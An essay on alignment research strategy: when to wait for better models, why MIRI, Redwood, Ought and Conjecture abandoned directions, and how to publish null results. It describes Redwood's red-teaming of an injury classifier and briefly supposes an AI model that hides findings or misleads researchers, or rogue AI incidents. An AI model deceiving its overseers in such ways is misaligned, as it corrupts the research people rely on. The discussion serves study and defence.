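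Whether waiting for better models makes a project finish sooner depends on whether the team can adopt them partway through. Suppose a project would take 24 months with today's models, and improvements double the team's speed every eight months. If the team has to keep the models it starts with, a project that begins after w months takes 24 × 2^(−w/8) months of work. If the team can upgrade continuously, it speeds up as it works.

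| When the team starts | Work needed, same models throughout | Finish | Work needed, with upgrades | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | Month 24 | 13.0 months | Month 13.0 |
| After 8 months | 12 months | Month 20 | 8.2 months | Month 16.2 |
| After 16 months | 6 months | Month 22 | 4.8 months | Month 20.8 |

Waiting eight months lets a team that can't upgrade finish four months sooner. If a team can upgrade, it always finishes soonest by starting now, so its reason to wait is to save labour. An eight-month wait delays its result by about three months but frees nearly five months for other work, which is worthwhile if that work is valuable and nobody needs the result urgently.

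The assumed doubling is generous, because models don't speed up every part of research equally. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two projects but rejected good hypotheses after weak experiments. A team might therefore postpone a large software build while it works out its research question, collects difficult examples and designs the controls. It would then have a way to judge the agents' work once they were good enough to build the software.

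Delay is harder to justify in alignment than in most fields, because the models that would make the research easier may be among those it is meant to make safe. Suppose waiting a year reduces the resources a project needs from 20 points to 5, but also reduces the chance that the result arrives in time from 80% to 50%. If a timely result is worth 100 points on the same scale, starting now has an expected net value of 60 points and waiting has one of 45. Waiting would be better if a timely result were worth less than 50 points, because the 15 points saved would then exceed the expected value lost through delay.

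Relying on future models also assumes that researchers can trust them. Ammann lists this among her programme's open questions, because how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is. For proofs, a small checker removes much of the problem, though someone still has to check that the specification describes the right thing. Much alignment research has no equivalent checker. A model that makes mistakes about deception, or hides what it finds, could produce a convincing but wrong study. Researchers therefore have to do some of the work on checking models before they start the work that depends on those models.

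Waiting can also become a habit, since there will always be a better model next year. A team that postpones a project should write down which ability it is waiting for and when it will review the decision. For example, it could prepare ten small experiments, each with a planted fault, and start the project when an agent finds at least nine of the faults. If no agent has done so after six months, the team should decide again whether to wait, do the work itself or give up the idea.

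## What research groups have reported about the directions they left

Groups that give up a research direction sometimes publish their reasons. Two of the fullest accounts in alignment research come from non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research. Redwood published measurements that readers can check, but MIRI kept most of the abandoned work secret, so readers have to take its word for what went wrong.

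### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI expected very capable systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method for today's models, to be too opaque to align. In 2017 it started looking for an alternative that would be as widely applicable but transparent by design. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described a plan to build software to test the researchers' intuitions and invited engineers to join.

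MIRI was optimistic about the research. A predecessor had begun about three years earlier, and Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually help with every basic alignment problem. But he admitted that the case for progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. MIRI had decided not to share the technical details, so few outsiders could check those arguments.

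At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had implemented its ideas badly, the problem was too difficult, or the theory was wrong.

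Soares could stop without choosing between these explanations. He stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly. He thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should replace a project that was too slow to meet it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a deadline can matter. Suppose a programme needs 20 more years, and dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in each year it hasn't yet arrived, with a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The programme then has a 25% chance of finishing in time, even if its theory is correct. If correcting a mistake doubled the team's pace, that chance would rise to 50%. Looking for such a mistake is therefore worthwhile, but only if the search is likely to succeed and doesn't itself take years.

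Some of MIRI's staff tried to rescue the 2017 work, some started different experiments, and some left because MIRI was moving away from the kind of research that suited them. Soares still had some hope for the theory, and MIRI considered carrying parts of it into later plans. MIRI also continued Agent Foundations, its older programme of mathematical work on questions such as how an AI system can reason about a world that contains the system itself.

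MIRI announced that the work had failed almost four years after starting it and a year after first expressing disappointment publicly. Delay was expensive, since the whole organisation spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although part of that went to other work.

MIRI also changed how it worked that year, with many of its researchers living and working together in rural areas during the pandemic. They reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the questions that would change their minds, and more changes of direction as a result. MIRI counted leaving the 2017 work as the biggest of these changes. This weakly suggests that running such experiments in 2018 would have led MIRI to abandon that work sooner.

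### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a more promising plan. In 2023 it decided to prioritize policy and communication over research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained in MIRI's 2024 strategy update that it would now try to persuade governments to agree on an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans.

MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its researchers had expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because policymakers and members of the public had reacted more sensibly to warnings about extinction than it had predicted. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

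This is the comparison between a project and its best alternative, and because MIRI stated it openly, readers could dispute particular parts of it. In a footnote to the update, a colleague disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that technical work on safety standards would do more for regulation than public arguments would. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

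The change affected the Agent Foundations team in June 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

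MIRI still does some technical research, though much less than before. It is now in a strong financial position. Its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a $6 million target, but two later gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was a New York Times bestseller. MIRI also introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, in *Announcing* (2026).

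This evidence doesn't establish whether MIRI's pivot was right. Donations show that donors like the new plan. MIRI noted on its website that by autumn 2026, heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees were calling for a possible slowdown. But it also mentioned a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, which might have prompted the same calls without MIRI's campaign.

### Redwood's injury classifier

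In September 2021, Redwood Research described a project it had recently begun. A language model would continue a story, and a second model, the classifier, would reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Redwood wanted a classifier that never, as far as anyone could tell, let an injury through. The task was a proxy for keeping a powerful AI system from ever doing something catastrophic.

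Redwood Research used adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that fool a model and researchers then train the model on those inputs. Its adversaries were people working unaided, software that paraphrased text automatically, and people with a tool that helped them rewrite a passage until the classifier missed the injury.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported that they could set the classifier to reject anything remotely suspicious without making the remaining continuations worse. In random samples, this cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to a few thousandths of a percent. Adversarial training also made deliberate attacks take longer.

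| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors with the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractors without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Doubling the time is a real improvement but falls far short of the original aim. A contractor with the tool would find about 37 failures in an eight-hour day before the training and about 18 after it.

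Redwood's first report, in May 2022, had made the project sound more successful than this. In September, the group published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, where it admitted that the classifier fell well short of the original aim. Adversarial training had not made failures in random samples any rarer. In a note added to the top of the first report, Redwood called its tone "overly positive" given the weak results.

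One of the corrections concerned Redwood's claim that contractors with the tool could find a failure for about $8, roughly 1,000 times cheaper than finding one in random samples. A reader pointed out that contractors without the tool would also do much better than random sampling. Redwood agreed, and by then it had compared contractors with and without the tool. As the table shows, the tool made them only 1.5 to 1.7 times faster.

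Redwood thought poor choices in its own training process might explain the failure, so it didn't conclude that adversarial training can't produce very high reliability. In hindsight, it would have defined the task differently and fine-tuned the model that wrote the stories. Making those changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the group thought it could learn faster in simpler settings, so it dropped the project about a year after describing it.

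### The dispute over Redwood's changes of direction

Redwood next worked mainly on interpretability, trying to explain, part by part, how a network carries out a particular task. One well-received paper did this for a small language model identifying which person a sentence referred to. Redwood then brought in 30 to 50 mostly junior people for a short programme that applied such methods to other tasks. By early 2023, Redwood was already moving away from interpretability.

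That year, outside critics argued that two of Redwood's pivots had been needlessly disruptive, with several people losing their jobs each time. About ten people had left through layoffs and resignations, and the research staff had shrunk from a peak of 15 to ten. The critics praised Redwood's willingness to drop an approach that wasn't working, which they thought many academic laboratories lacked. But they said Redwood expanded its projects before de-risking them and had too few senior machine-learning researchers to spot the problems.

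The critics were also not surprised that the injury project failed. For almost a decade, hundreds or even thousands of researchers had been trying to make models resist adversarial inputs. On one standard set of images, the best defence still got fewer than half its answers right when an attacker made barely visible changes. The critics thought a more thorough look at earlier work would have saved a lot of time and money.

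Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, answered some of these points. He agreed with a commenter that a better comparison was with earlier projects in which people searched for text that fooled a model. He had tried a model from one of them, Meta's Dynabench, and found it much less robust than Redwood's. He also said that around a third of the $20 million the critics mentioned had gone to running Constellation, a shared office, rather than to Redwood's own work. He expected most of Redwood's value to come from futures in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far.

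Thomas's comparison is a fair defence of trying the project, but a weaker one of how fast Redwood grew. If a direction has a 30% chance of lasting, a group that hires ten people for it has a 70% chance of needing to find them other work. The group could learn much the same thing from a three-month test with two people, and would put far fewer jobs at risk. The critics also thought that Redwood could have left the injury project sooner. This is consistent with their complaint about disruption, since an early change affects fewer people.

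Redwood later came close to closing. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who lead its research, say that after their first paper on AI control they considered dissolving the organisation and joining AI companies to put the idea into practice. AI control means safety measures designed to work even if a model is misaligned. When staff asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "Not at all. Who knows?", and this honesty helped them plan. Shlegeris and Greenblatt eventually kept Redwood going as an independent group.

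### Ought and Conjecture

Other groups have changed course without such a clear failure. Ought, a non-profit, began by studying whether people could answer a hard question by splitting it into small steps, with each person seeing only one step. If this worked, people might be able to supervise a very capable AI system by checking its reasoning piece by piece. In some of Ought's experiments, participants judged claims about film reviews from short fragments of argument.

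As language models improved, Ought switched to using them to carry out the steps. It built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate company. The group kept the idea of breaking reasoning into parts that a person can inspect, but changed nearly everything else. Elicit's success doesn't answer the original question, because users can find a summary helpful without being able to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

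Conjecture, a London company founded in early 2022, published a retrospective after eight months. By then it had worked on interpretability, theories of what language models are, and how alignment research should be done, and had run a programme for new researchers. A few months later it announced a different main plan, to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow.

Eight months is too short to judge most directions. If a sound direction takes two years on average to produce its first important result, and success is equally likely at any moment, it has a 28% chance of producing one within eight months (1 − e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.28). A retrospective this early is more useful as a dated record of what the group believed, which it can later compare with what happened.

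### What happens to the people

Researchers who have specialised in a direction usually lose the most when their group leaves it. Abram Demski, a former Agent Foundations researcher at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that discussions about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. More than a month after losing his job, he still had no funding and was asking readers to support his work through monthly donations.

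People inside and outside MIRI told Demski that he should carry on with roughly the same research. MIRI could have been right to stop paying for the work while he was right to continue it, because MIRI was comparing the research with its policy campaign, and Demski had years of experience in this research and no particular advantage as a campaigner.

He had also left MIRI feeling burned out on highly secretive work. He thought secrecy had slowed the research significantly by cutting off feedback, though he knew some colleagues disagreed. Secrecy can also hurt people when a project ends, because they have less published work to show an employer or funder.

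A group should include this lost time when it weighs a pivot. If five people each lose three months to the decision and another three to finding new positions, the team loses 30 person-months before anyone has begun to learn a new subject. That loss justifies deciding quickly, telling people early, and paying them for long enough to write up their results and find other work, but it doesn't justify continuing a hopeless project.

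Work that one organisation drops sometimes continues at another. One researcher outside MIRI at first thought it was a serious mistake to drop the team. After talking to its members, he decided that they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. In 2026, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat joined a new team at Resolution, an alignment organisation. Gillen says in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the new team will continue in the spirit of the old MIRI team and try to use AI to speed up the research.

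Jeremy Gillen, who is also on the team, agrees with much of MIRI's reasoning. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally a higher priority, but he still sees value in continuing. Resolution can probably afford the attempt because it has a $160 million grant, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, though that money is for the whole organisation.

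### The pivot penalty

For *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents. They found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work tended to have. The pattern held across most fields and career stages, and it grew stronger over five decades.

For papers, they measured the size of a pivot by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author cited before. The size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the lists have no journals in common. For example, if a researcher used to cite journals A and B equally often and now cites B and C equally often, the lists can be written as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, so the size of the pivot is 1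 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The researchers counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots reached this level, compared with about 2% of those with the largest.

The difference doesn't show that pivoting caused all the loss. Researchers may move because their old work is going badly, and their next papers might have done poorly anyway. To reduce this problem, Hill and colleagues looked at external shocks, such as the retraction of a paper that researchers had been building on, or the arrival of COVID-19. Larger moves were still associated with lower impact. But people who change subject because of a pandemic may have less time to prepare than a team that plans its move.

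Citations are also a poor measure of what an alignment team wants to achieve. And the study can't show how the same people would have done if they had stayed in a failing direction, which is the comparison a team has to make.

The penalty should still affect the estimates. After their four failures, the pair with the lie-detecting probe valued continuing at 10 points, an unrelated project at 20, and a pivot that reused their data at 32. Suppose they had forgotten to allow for their inexperience, which lowers the chance of success by a tenth for the pivot and by half for the unrelated project. Correcting for this reduces the pivot to 28.5 points and the unrelated project to 7.5, slightly worse than continuing. The reductions are invented, but the study is a good reason to be more sceptical of distant projects than of nearby ones.

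### What a useful retrospective contains

A good retrospective would state any doubts about the cause of failure, as MIRI did, and would also supply numbers and correct earlier claims, as Redwood did.

| Entry | Why readers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The original aim and forecast, copied from a dated document | They can see how far the result fell short | Redwood wanted no injurious continuations at all |
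| The results, with a fair baseline | They can judge the evidence for themselves | The rewriting tool was 1.5 to 1.7 times faster than working without it, not 1,000 times cheaper |
| Every explanation the team couldn't rule out | They won't mistake a failed implementation for a failed direction | Soares listed three possible causes |
| The dates of the first doubts and of the decision | They can learn whether the team waited too long | MIRI was disappointed in 2019 and changed course in 2020 |
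| The alternative that the team preferred | They may not have the same alternative | MIRI had become more hopeful about policy |
| Disagreements within the group | They can see which judgements were close | A colleague argued for keeping more research at MIRI |
| Money spent, people affected, and what became of the work | They can estimate the full cost, and pick up what is left | Former MIRI researchers resumed Agent Foundations at Resolution |
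| What would justify returning | They will know when to look again | Barnes and Christiano described which arguments debate might still handle |

The team should draft most of this before choosing its next project, because enthusiasm for a new idea can make the old one look worse than it did at the time. It should also ask someone who disagreed with the decision to read the draft. If the team later finds that it overstated something, it can follow Redwood's example and put the correction at the top of the original report, where new readers will see it.

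### What self-written accounts can't show

Memory is unreliable, even among people trying to be fair. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one commenter described his exchanges with MIRI staff from around 2016 to 2018. He later found the original messages, realized he had misremembered important details, and added a warning to his comment.

Organisations also simplify their past. While fundraising, MIRI (2025) said that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In a longer history published less than two years earlier, Bourgon says that the founders first wanted to build such AI as fast as possible, that they turned to alignment around 2003, and that from about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built communities of people interested in the problem. The short version isn't dishonest, but a reader who relied on it would miss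 several changes of direction. Documents written at the time, such as Soares's optimistic 2018 post, are safer to rely on.

The published accounts also aren't a random sample. Suppose 20 groups change direction and half do well afterwards. If eight of the successful groups write about it but only two of the others do, 80% of the published accounts will describe a pivot that worked. The bias can also run the other way, because a group that is comfortable with its new work may see no reason to write about the old work. Other cases are hidden because groups keep their research private. Much of MIRI's research stayed private, and Redwood's critics say a significant part of Redwood's did too.

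A group that depends on donors or hopes to recruit staff has reasons to present a failure as a lesson learned. A group's past record may also be a poor predictor of what it will do next. In the fundraiser discussion, MIRI's representative said the institute planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so donors could draw only limited conclusions from its history.

MIRI can't know what its 2017 programme would have produced with five more years, and Redwood can't know whether a better-defined task would have given it a reliable classifier. The new team at Resolution comes closest to a second attempt, but it is reviving Agent Foundations, not the secret work of 2017, and it has AI tools that MIRI didn't have in 2024. If its theories prove useful, that would suggest Agent Foundations had promise, but it wouldn't show that MIRI's old team could have reached the same results by now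 if MIRI had kept that team.

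## Publishing null results

A null result is a finding that an expected effect or improvement did not appear. Retrospectives explain why a group left a whole direction, but most failures are smaller, such as one method that didn't beat its baseline, and researchers often tell nobody outside the team about them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation in which about two thirds of the null results were never written up.

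### What private failures cost

Suppose 40 groups study lie detection, and a certain kind of probe looks promising but can't work. Each group has a 10% chance per year of trying it, and an attempt takes two people three months. If nobody reports a failure, each group has a 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% chance of trying the probe within three years, so we'd expect about 11 groups to try it.

Suppose the first group publishes its null result six months after starting. In that time, about 39 × (1 − 0.9^0.5) ≈ 2 other groups start, so three groups try the probe instead of 11. The report prevents nearly eight attempts and saves about 47 person-months. If only half the remaining groups find and believe the report, it still saves about 23 person-months.

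Some repetition is useful, because a second group may do the experiment better and find that the idea works. But groups that don't know about each other's failures can't count them as evidence.

Leaving null results unpublished also makes lucky results look more reliable than they are. At the usual 5% significance level, a method that is no better than the baseline will appear significantly better about 2.5% of the time. If 11 groups try it independently, the chance that at least one gets such a result is 1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 24%. If only the lucky group publishes, readers see one success and no failures.

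Lee argues that sharing failures has become more worthwhile because language models can search records that no person would have time to read. He offers no experiments, but *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a small one in which research agents worked on physics simulations. The agents solved none of three tasks without records, one with records of earlier successes, and all three with records of earlier failures. Three tasks are too few to show how large the benefit is. Kirgis and colleagues also found that agents can reject good ideas on weak evidence, and a badly supported failure report would encourage this.

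### How large publication bias is

Publication bias means that a study's result affects its chance of being published. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. If half of 100 trials were positive, readers would see 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones, so the drugs would seem to work in 67% of trials instead of 50%.

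Psychologists have a partial remedy called a Registered Report. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish the paper whatever they find, as long as they follow the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the Registered Reports.

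Publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt. But preregistering a study, which means publishing its plan in advance, doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. It left out Registered Reports and found no lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies. Two earlier comparisons that did find a lower share had included Registered Reports. The journal's promise to publish may therefore matter more than the plan, although the preregistered studies typically had larger samples.

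The best count of published negative results in machine learning comes from a field far from alignment. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of 82 papers, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, four claimed that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

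But 60 of the 76 papers that reported beating a standard method had used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough machine-learning solution with a slow, highly accurate standard one, even though the standard method could also have run faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. They chose mainly highly cited papers, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Still, several of the reported successes would have been null results if the researchers had used stronger baselines.

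### What makes a null result informative

A null result is useful if it changes what a reader would try next. It can do this only if the experiment rules out the less interesting explanations.

| What the experiment needs | What may be wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A good reason to expect success | Nobody else would have tried the idea |
| A fair test | The new method had less tuning or worse data than the baseline |
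| A strong baseline, free of leaked answers | The method seems to win against a weak baseline, or loses to one that had seen the answers |
| Enough data | The experiment missed an effect worth having |
| A positive control | The code couldn't have detected any effect |
| A diagnosis | Readers can't tell which related methods will also fail |

Researchers who don't check that their comparisons are fair can report a false failure as well as a false success. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) examines a detector of faked videos with extra components for analysing image frequencies. These components gave no detectable gain once the researchers trained the compared versions the same way. The detector as first specified also seemed to fall short, but the shortfall disappeared when they changed its whole training procedure.

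Lee suggests labelling each failure as a flawed experiment, a sound experiment with a negative outcome, or unclear. He thinks a flawed experiment is worth publishing only if the mistake is common enough that others would repeat it. The labels are untested, but a team could easily put one in the first paragraph of its report.

### Separating "no useful effect" from "not measured well enough"

Suppose the pair with the lie-detecting probe find that it leads the baseline by 1 percentage point. They decided beforehand that a developer would use it only if it led by at least 5 points. The confidence interval determines whether they have shown that the probe isn't useful.

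If both methods are tested on the same questions and the variance is 0.16 per question, as before, the standard error is √(0.16/n), which is 2.8 percentage points for 200 questions and 1.0 for 1,600.

| Questions | Measured lead | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 point | −4.5 to 6.5 | Not measured well enough |
| 1,600 | 1 point | −1.0 to 3.0 | No useful advantage |
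| 1,600 | 4 points | 2.0 to 6.0 | An advantage, but perhaps not a useful one |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.2 to 1.8 | An advantage, but too small to be useful |

The first two results are both "not statistically significant" because their intervals include zero, but of the two, only the second excludes a lead of 5 points. The last result is statistically significant, so a paper could present it as a success, but for a developer it means the same as the second.

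If the probe's true advantage is zero, about 500 questions give an 80% chance that the interval will exclude 5 points. If its true advantage is 2 points, the pair need about 1,400 questions, because 2 is closer to 5 than zero is. They should calculate how many questions they need before running the experiment. If they can use only 200, they will probably end up with a null result too imprecise to be useful.

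The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the pair picked. It doesn't account for a bug, an unusual model or a poor choice of lies, so they still need a positive control.

### How much explanation a failure needs

Researchers disagree about which failures are worth publishing. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* gives a reason to publish a failure only when the team can explain it, since the explanation rules out far more than the failed attempt does.

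*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers should stop treating performance as a proxy for a paper's worth, though null results shouldn't become the majority of published papers. Karl and colleagues also want researchers to explain their null results if possible. Researchers who can't should offer an intuition and some questions that might lead to an explanation, or at least say whether looking for one is worthwhile.

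Evidence from Registered Reports, which contain many null results, counts against the objection that publishing more failures would lower the quality of research. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers and rated the reports as equally novel and much more rigorous. But reviewers had approved the methods of these reports before the work began, so the result may not apply to failures that researchers write up afterwards.

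Another objection is that a method may fail only because nobody tuned it properly. Karl and colleagues reply that a small improvement may also depend on lucky settings. That is true, but *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a dialogue about language-processing research, points out that one working setting is enough to show that a method can work, while showing that it can't means ruling out every setting. One of its characters suggests that it may therefore be fair to set a higher bar for null results.

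As with any negative verdict, the more a null result claims to rule out, the more evidence it should need. A narrow claim such as "This probe, trained on these lies, lost to a judge model on these four models" needs about as much evidence as a claim that the probe beat the judge on those models. A team that can't explain its null result can still publish a narrow claim like this one, and should if other groups are about to try the same thing.

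*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) is about a different kind of failure, where a published claim turns out to be wrong. In one of its examples, a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) seemed better than a standard one because the standard one was badly tuned. The researcher who noticed this described it only on Twitter because he or she thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

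Their proposed track would have its own review standards, link each critique to the original paper, and let its authors respond. They acknowledge that the track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and would tell reviewers to reject critiques that concern only minor details. The main conference track already accepts good critiques sometimes, but they say reviewers are often indifferent to them.

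### Where researchers can publish in 2026

Conferences adopted part of both proposals this year. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked everyone submitting to its main track to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results". The two example papers for that category are a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once and a study showing that classical explanations of why models generalize don't work for deep learning.

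Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, a paper reporting a null result needs deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment didn't work as hoped. The result must contradict a widely held belief and change how people approach an important question, though the paper doesn't have to offer a solution. Most failed projects won't meet this standard, but a careful null result about a popular safety method might if many researchers expected the method to work.

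NeurIPS also gave reproductions an official track. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as an experiment in which researchers tried to reproduce published results. The organisers say in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) that failing to reproduce a result is as valuable as confirming it. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to studies of papers published since 2025 in leading conferences and journals.

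Once a study passes review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year, it can also reach NeurIPS through a separate journal track. TMLR papers make up 64 of the track's 88 papers this year, according to NeurIPS (2026). The cut-off for this year's track was 30 September, and the conference is in Sydney in December.

These changes meet only some of Schaeffer and colleagues' demands. Null results now have their own review criteria, but NeurIPS doesn't mention, in its descriptions of the two schemes, linking a critique to the original paper or letting its authors reply formally.

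| Venue | What it accepts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track, "Negative Results" | Surprising null results on important questions, with analysis | Contribution types introduced in 2026 |
| Reproducibility track at NeurIPS | Confirmations, partial replications and failed reproductions | Official for the first time in 2026, and now closed for the year |
| TMLR | Reproductions, among other research | Reviews all year |
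| "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops | Unexpected negative results in machine learning | Active when Karl and colleagues wrote in 2024 |
| Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP | Negative results with lessons for research on language processing | Active when Karl and colleagues wrote in 2024 |
| Alignment Forum | Informal research posts, including results below the bar for a paper | No submission deadline |

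Small venues for null results often don't last, so a team should check that a workshop has a current call before writing for it. Karl and colleagues mention an online journal that had become inactive and a special issue with no follow-up.

Other parts of computer science have similar venues. The *Call for Papers* for ISSRE, a software-engineering conference, invites researchers who have published a working solution to write a separate paper about the attempts that failed. ACM SIGCOMM's *ACM Workshop on Negative Results in Network Measurements (NetNeg)*, held in August 2026, accepted papers of up to six pages and two-page abstracts about lessons from failed experiments.

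Preregistration can help a team publish a null result, because a dated plan shows that the team didn't change its question after seeing the results. A workshop at NeurIPS in 2020 and its successor reviewed plans before any results existed, but Karl and colleagues say the practice hasn't caught on in machine learning. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), several researchers who tried a version of preregistration said it made their work more thoughtful or structured. But they all saw at least one obstacle to its wide use, and one said that it guarantees nothing unless researchers follow their plans.

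A team can preregister without a workshop by posting its criterion sheet publicly before the experiment. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) did much the same by putting each plan in a public code repository before a pilot study. Its researchers had also written a software check for the procedure, but later found no evidence that the check ever ran. The sheet's outside reader should therefore confirm that the team followed the plan.

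### Paper, workshop paper, forum post or short note

Forum posts suit results that are useful but incomplete. In a 2024 progress update on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a set of short pieces that didn't meet its bar for a paper. The team tried to state its confidence in each piece, and asked readers to treat the pieces like ideas a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

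In one piece, the DeepMind team reported that Anthropic's technique for reducing the number of SAE latents that never activate worked less well than the existing remedy. They then found a change that made it competitive. A few paragraphs were enough to help anyone choosing between the two methods. Smith and colleagues also used a forum post to publish their results on harmful requests, which they didn't think suited a paper.

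A short note can be as brief as a paragraph in the code repository or an appendix to a successful paper. Karl and colleagues want conferences to encourage such appendices but not reward them, because rewards might lead researchers to invent failures.

How many hours to spend writing up a null result depends mainly on how many other groups would otherwise try the idea. All the figures in the table are guesses. An attempt is assumed to take 960 hours (six person-months), and a more polished format is assumed to prevent a larger share of later attempts. The last three columns give the hours other groups save minus the hours spent writing.

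| Format | Hours to write | Later attempts prevented | Net hours, if nearly 8 groups would try it | Net hours, if one group would | Net hours, if there is a 10% chance that one would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 6 | 10% | 740 | 90 | 4 |
| Forum post | 30 | 25% | 1,840 | 210 | −6 |
| Workshop paper | 80 | 30% | 2,170 | 208 | −51 |
| Full paper | 300 | 50% | 3,450 | 180 | −252 |

A null result is worth a full paper if the idea is popular and a note if it is obscure. For ideas in between, a forum post is a good default because it is as useful as a workshop paper and takes less work. The pair with the lie-detecting probe could spend an afternoon asking other groups whether they plan to try something similar, then choose a format based on the answers.

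The table leaves out the benefit to the researchers. An early-career researcher may need the peer-reviewed paper, and a team may need detailed notes for its own later attempt. Posting first and writing the paper afterwards gets the warning out sooner, but researchers should check the venue's rules, since NetNeg, for example, accepted only unpublished work.

Whatever the format, the report should begin with what the team tried, what it expected and what effect sizes the data rule out. It should then give the baseline, the positive control, the best explanation for the null result and the team's confidence in that explanation. Karl and colleagues think usable code matters more for a null result than for a success, because readers will suspect a bug.

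### Reasons to withhold or delay

The best reason to delay publication is that the result may be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers claimed that a method for making image classifiers resist attack wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. A team about to report that somebody else's method fails should send the draft and code to the method's developers and give them a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to look for mistakes.

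Publishing some failures would help an attacker. Suppose the pair find that a lie detector already in use misses any lie phrased as a question. Karl and colleagues suggest asking whether a newly discovered failure endangers an important application and how people could counter it. The pair should tell the developer privately and agree on a publication date. If there is no fix by then, the pair could publish the failure rate without the phrasing that causes it.

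Publishing the test itself can also do harm. If the questions end up in the training data of later models, those models may learn to recognise them. The team can release the code and a sample of the questions, and share the rest with researchers who ask.

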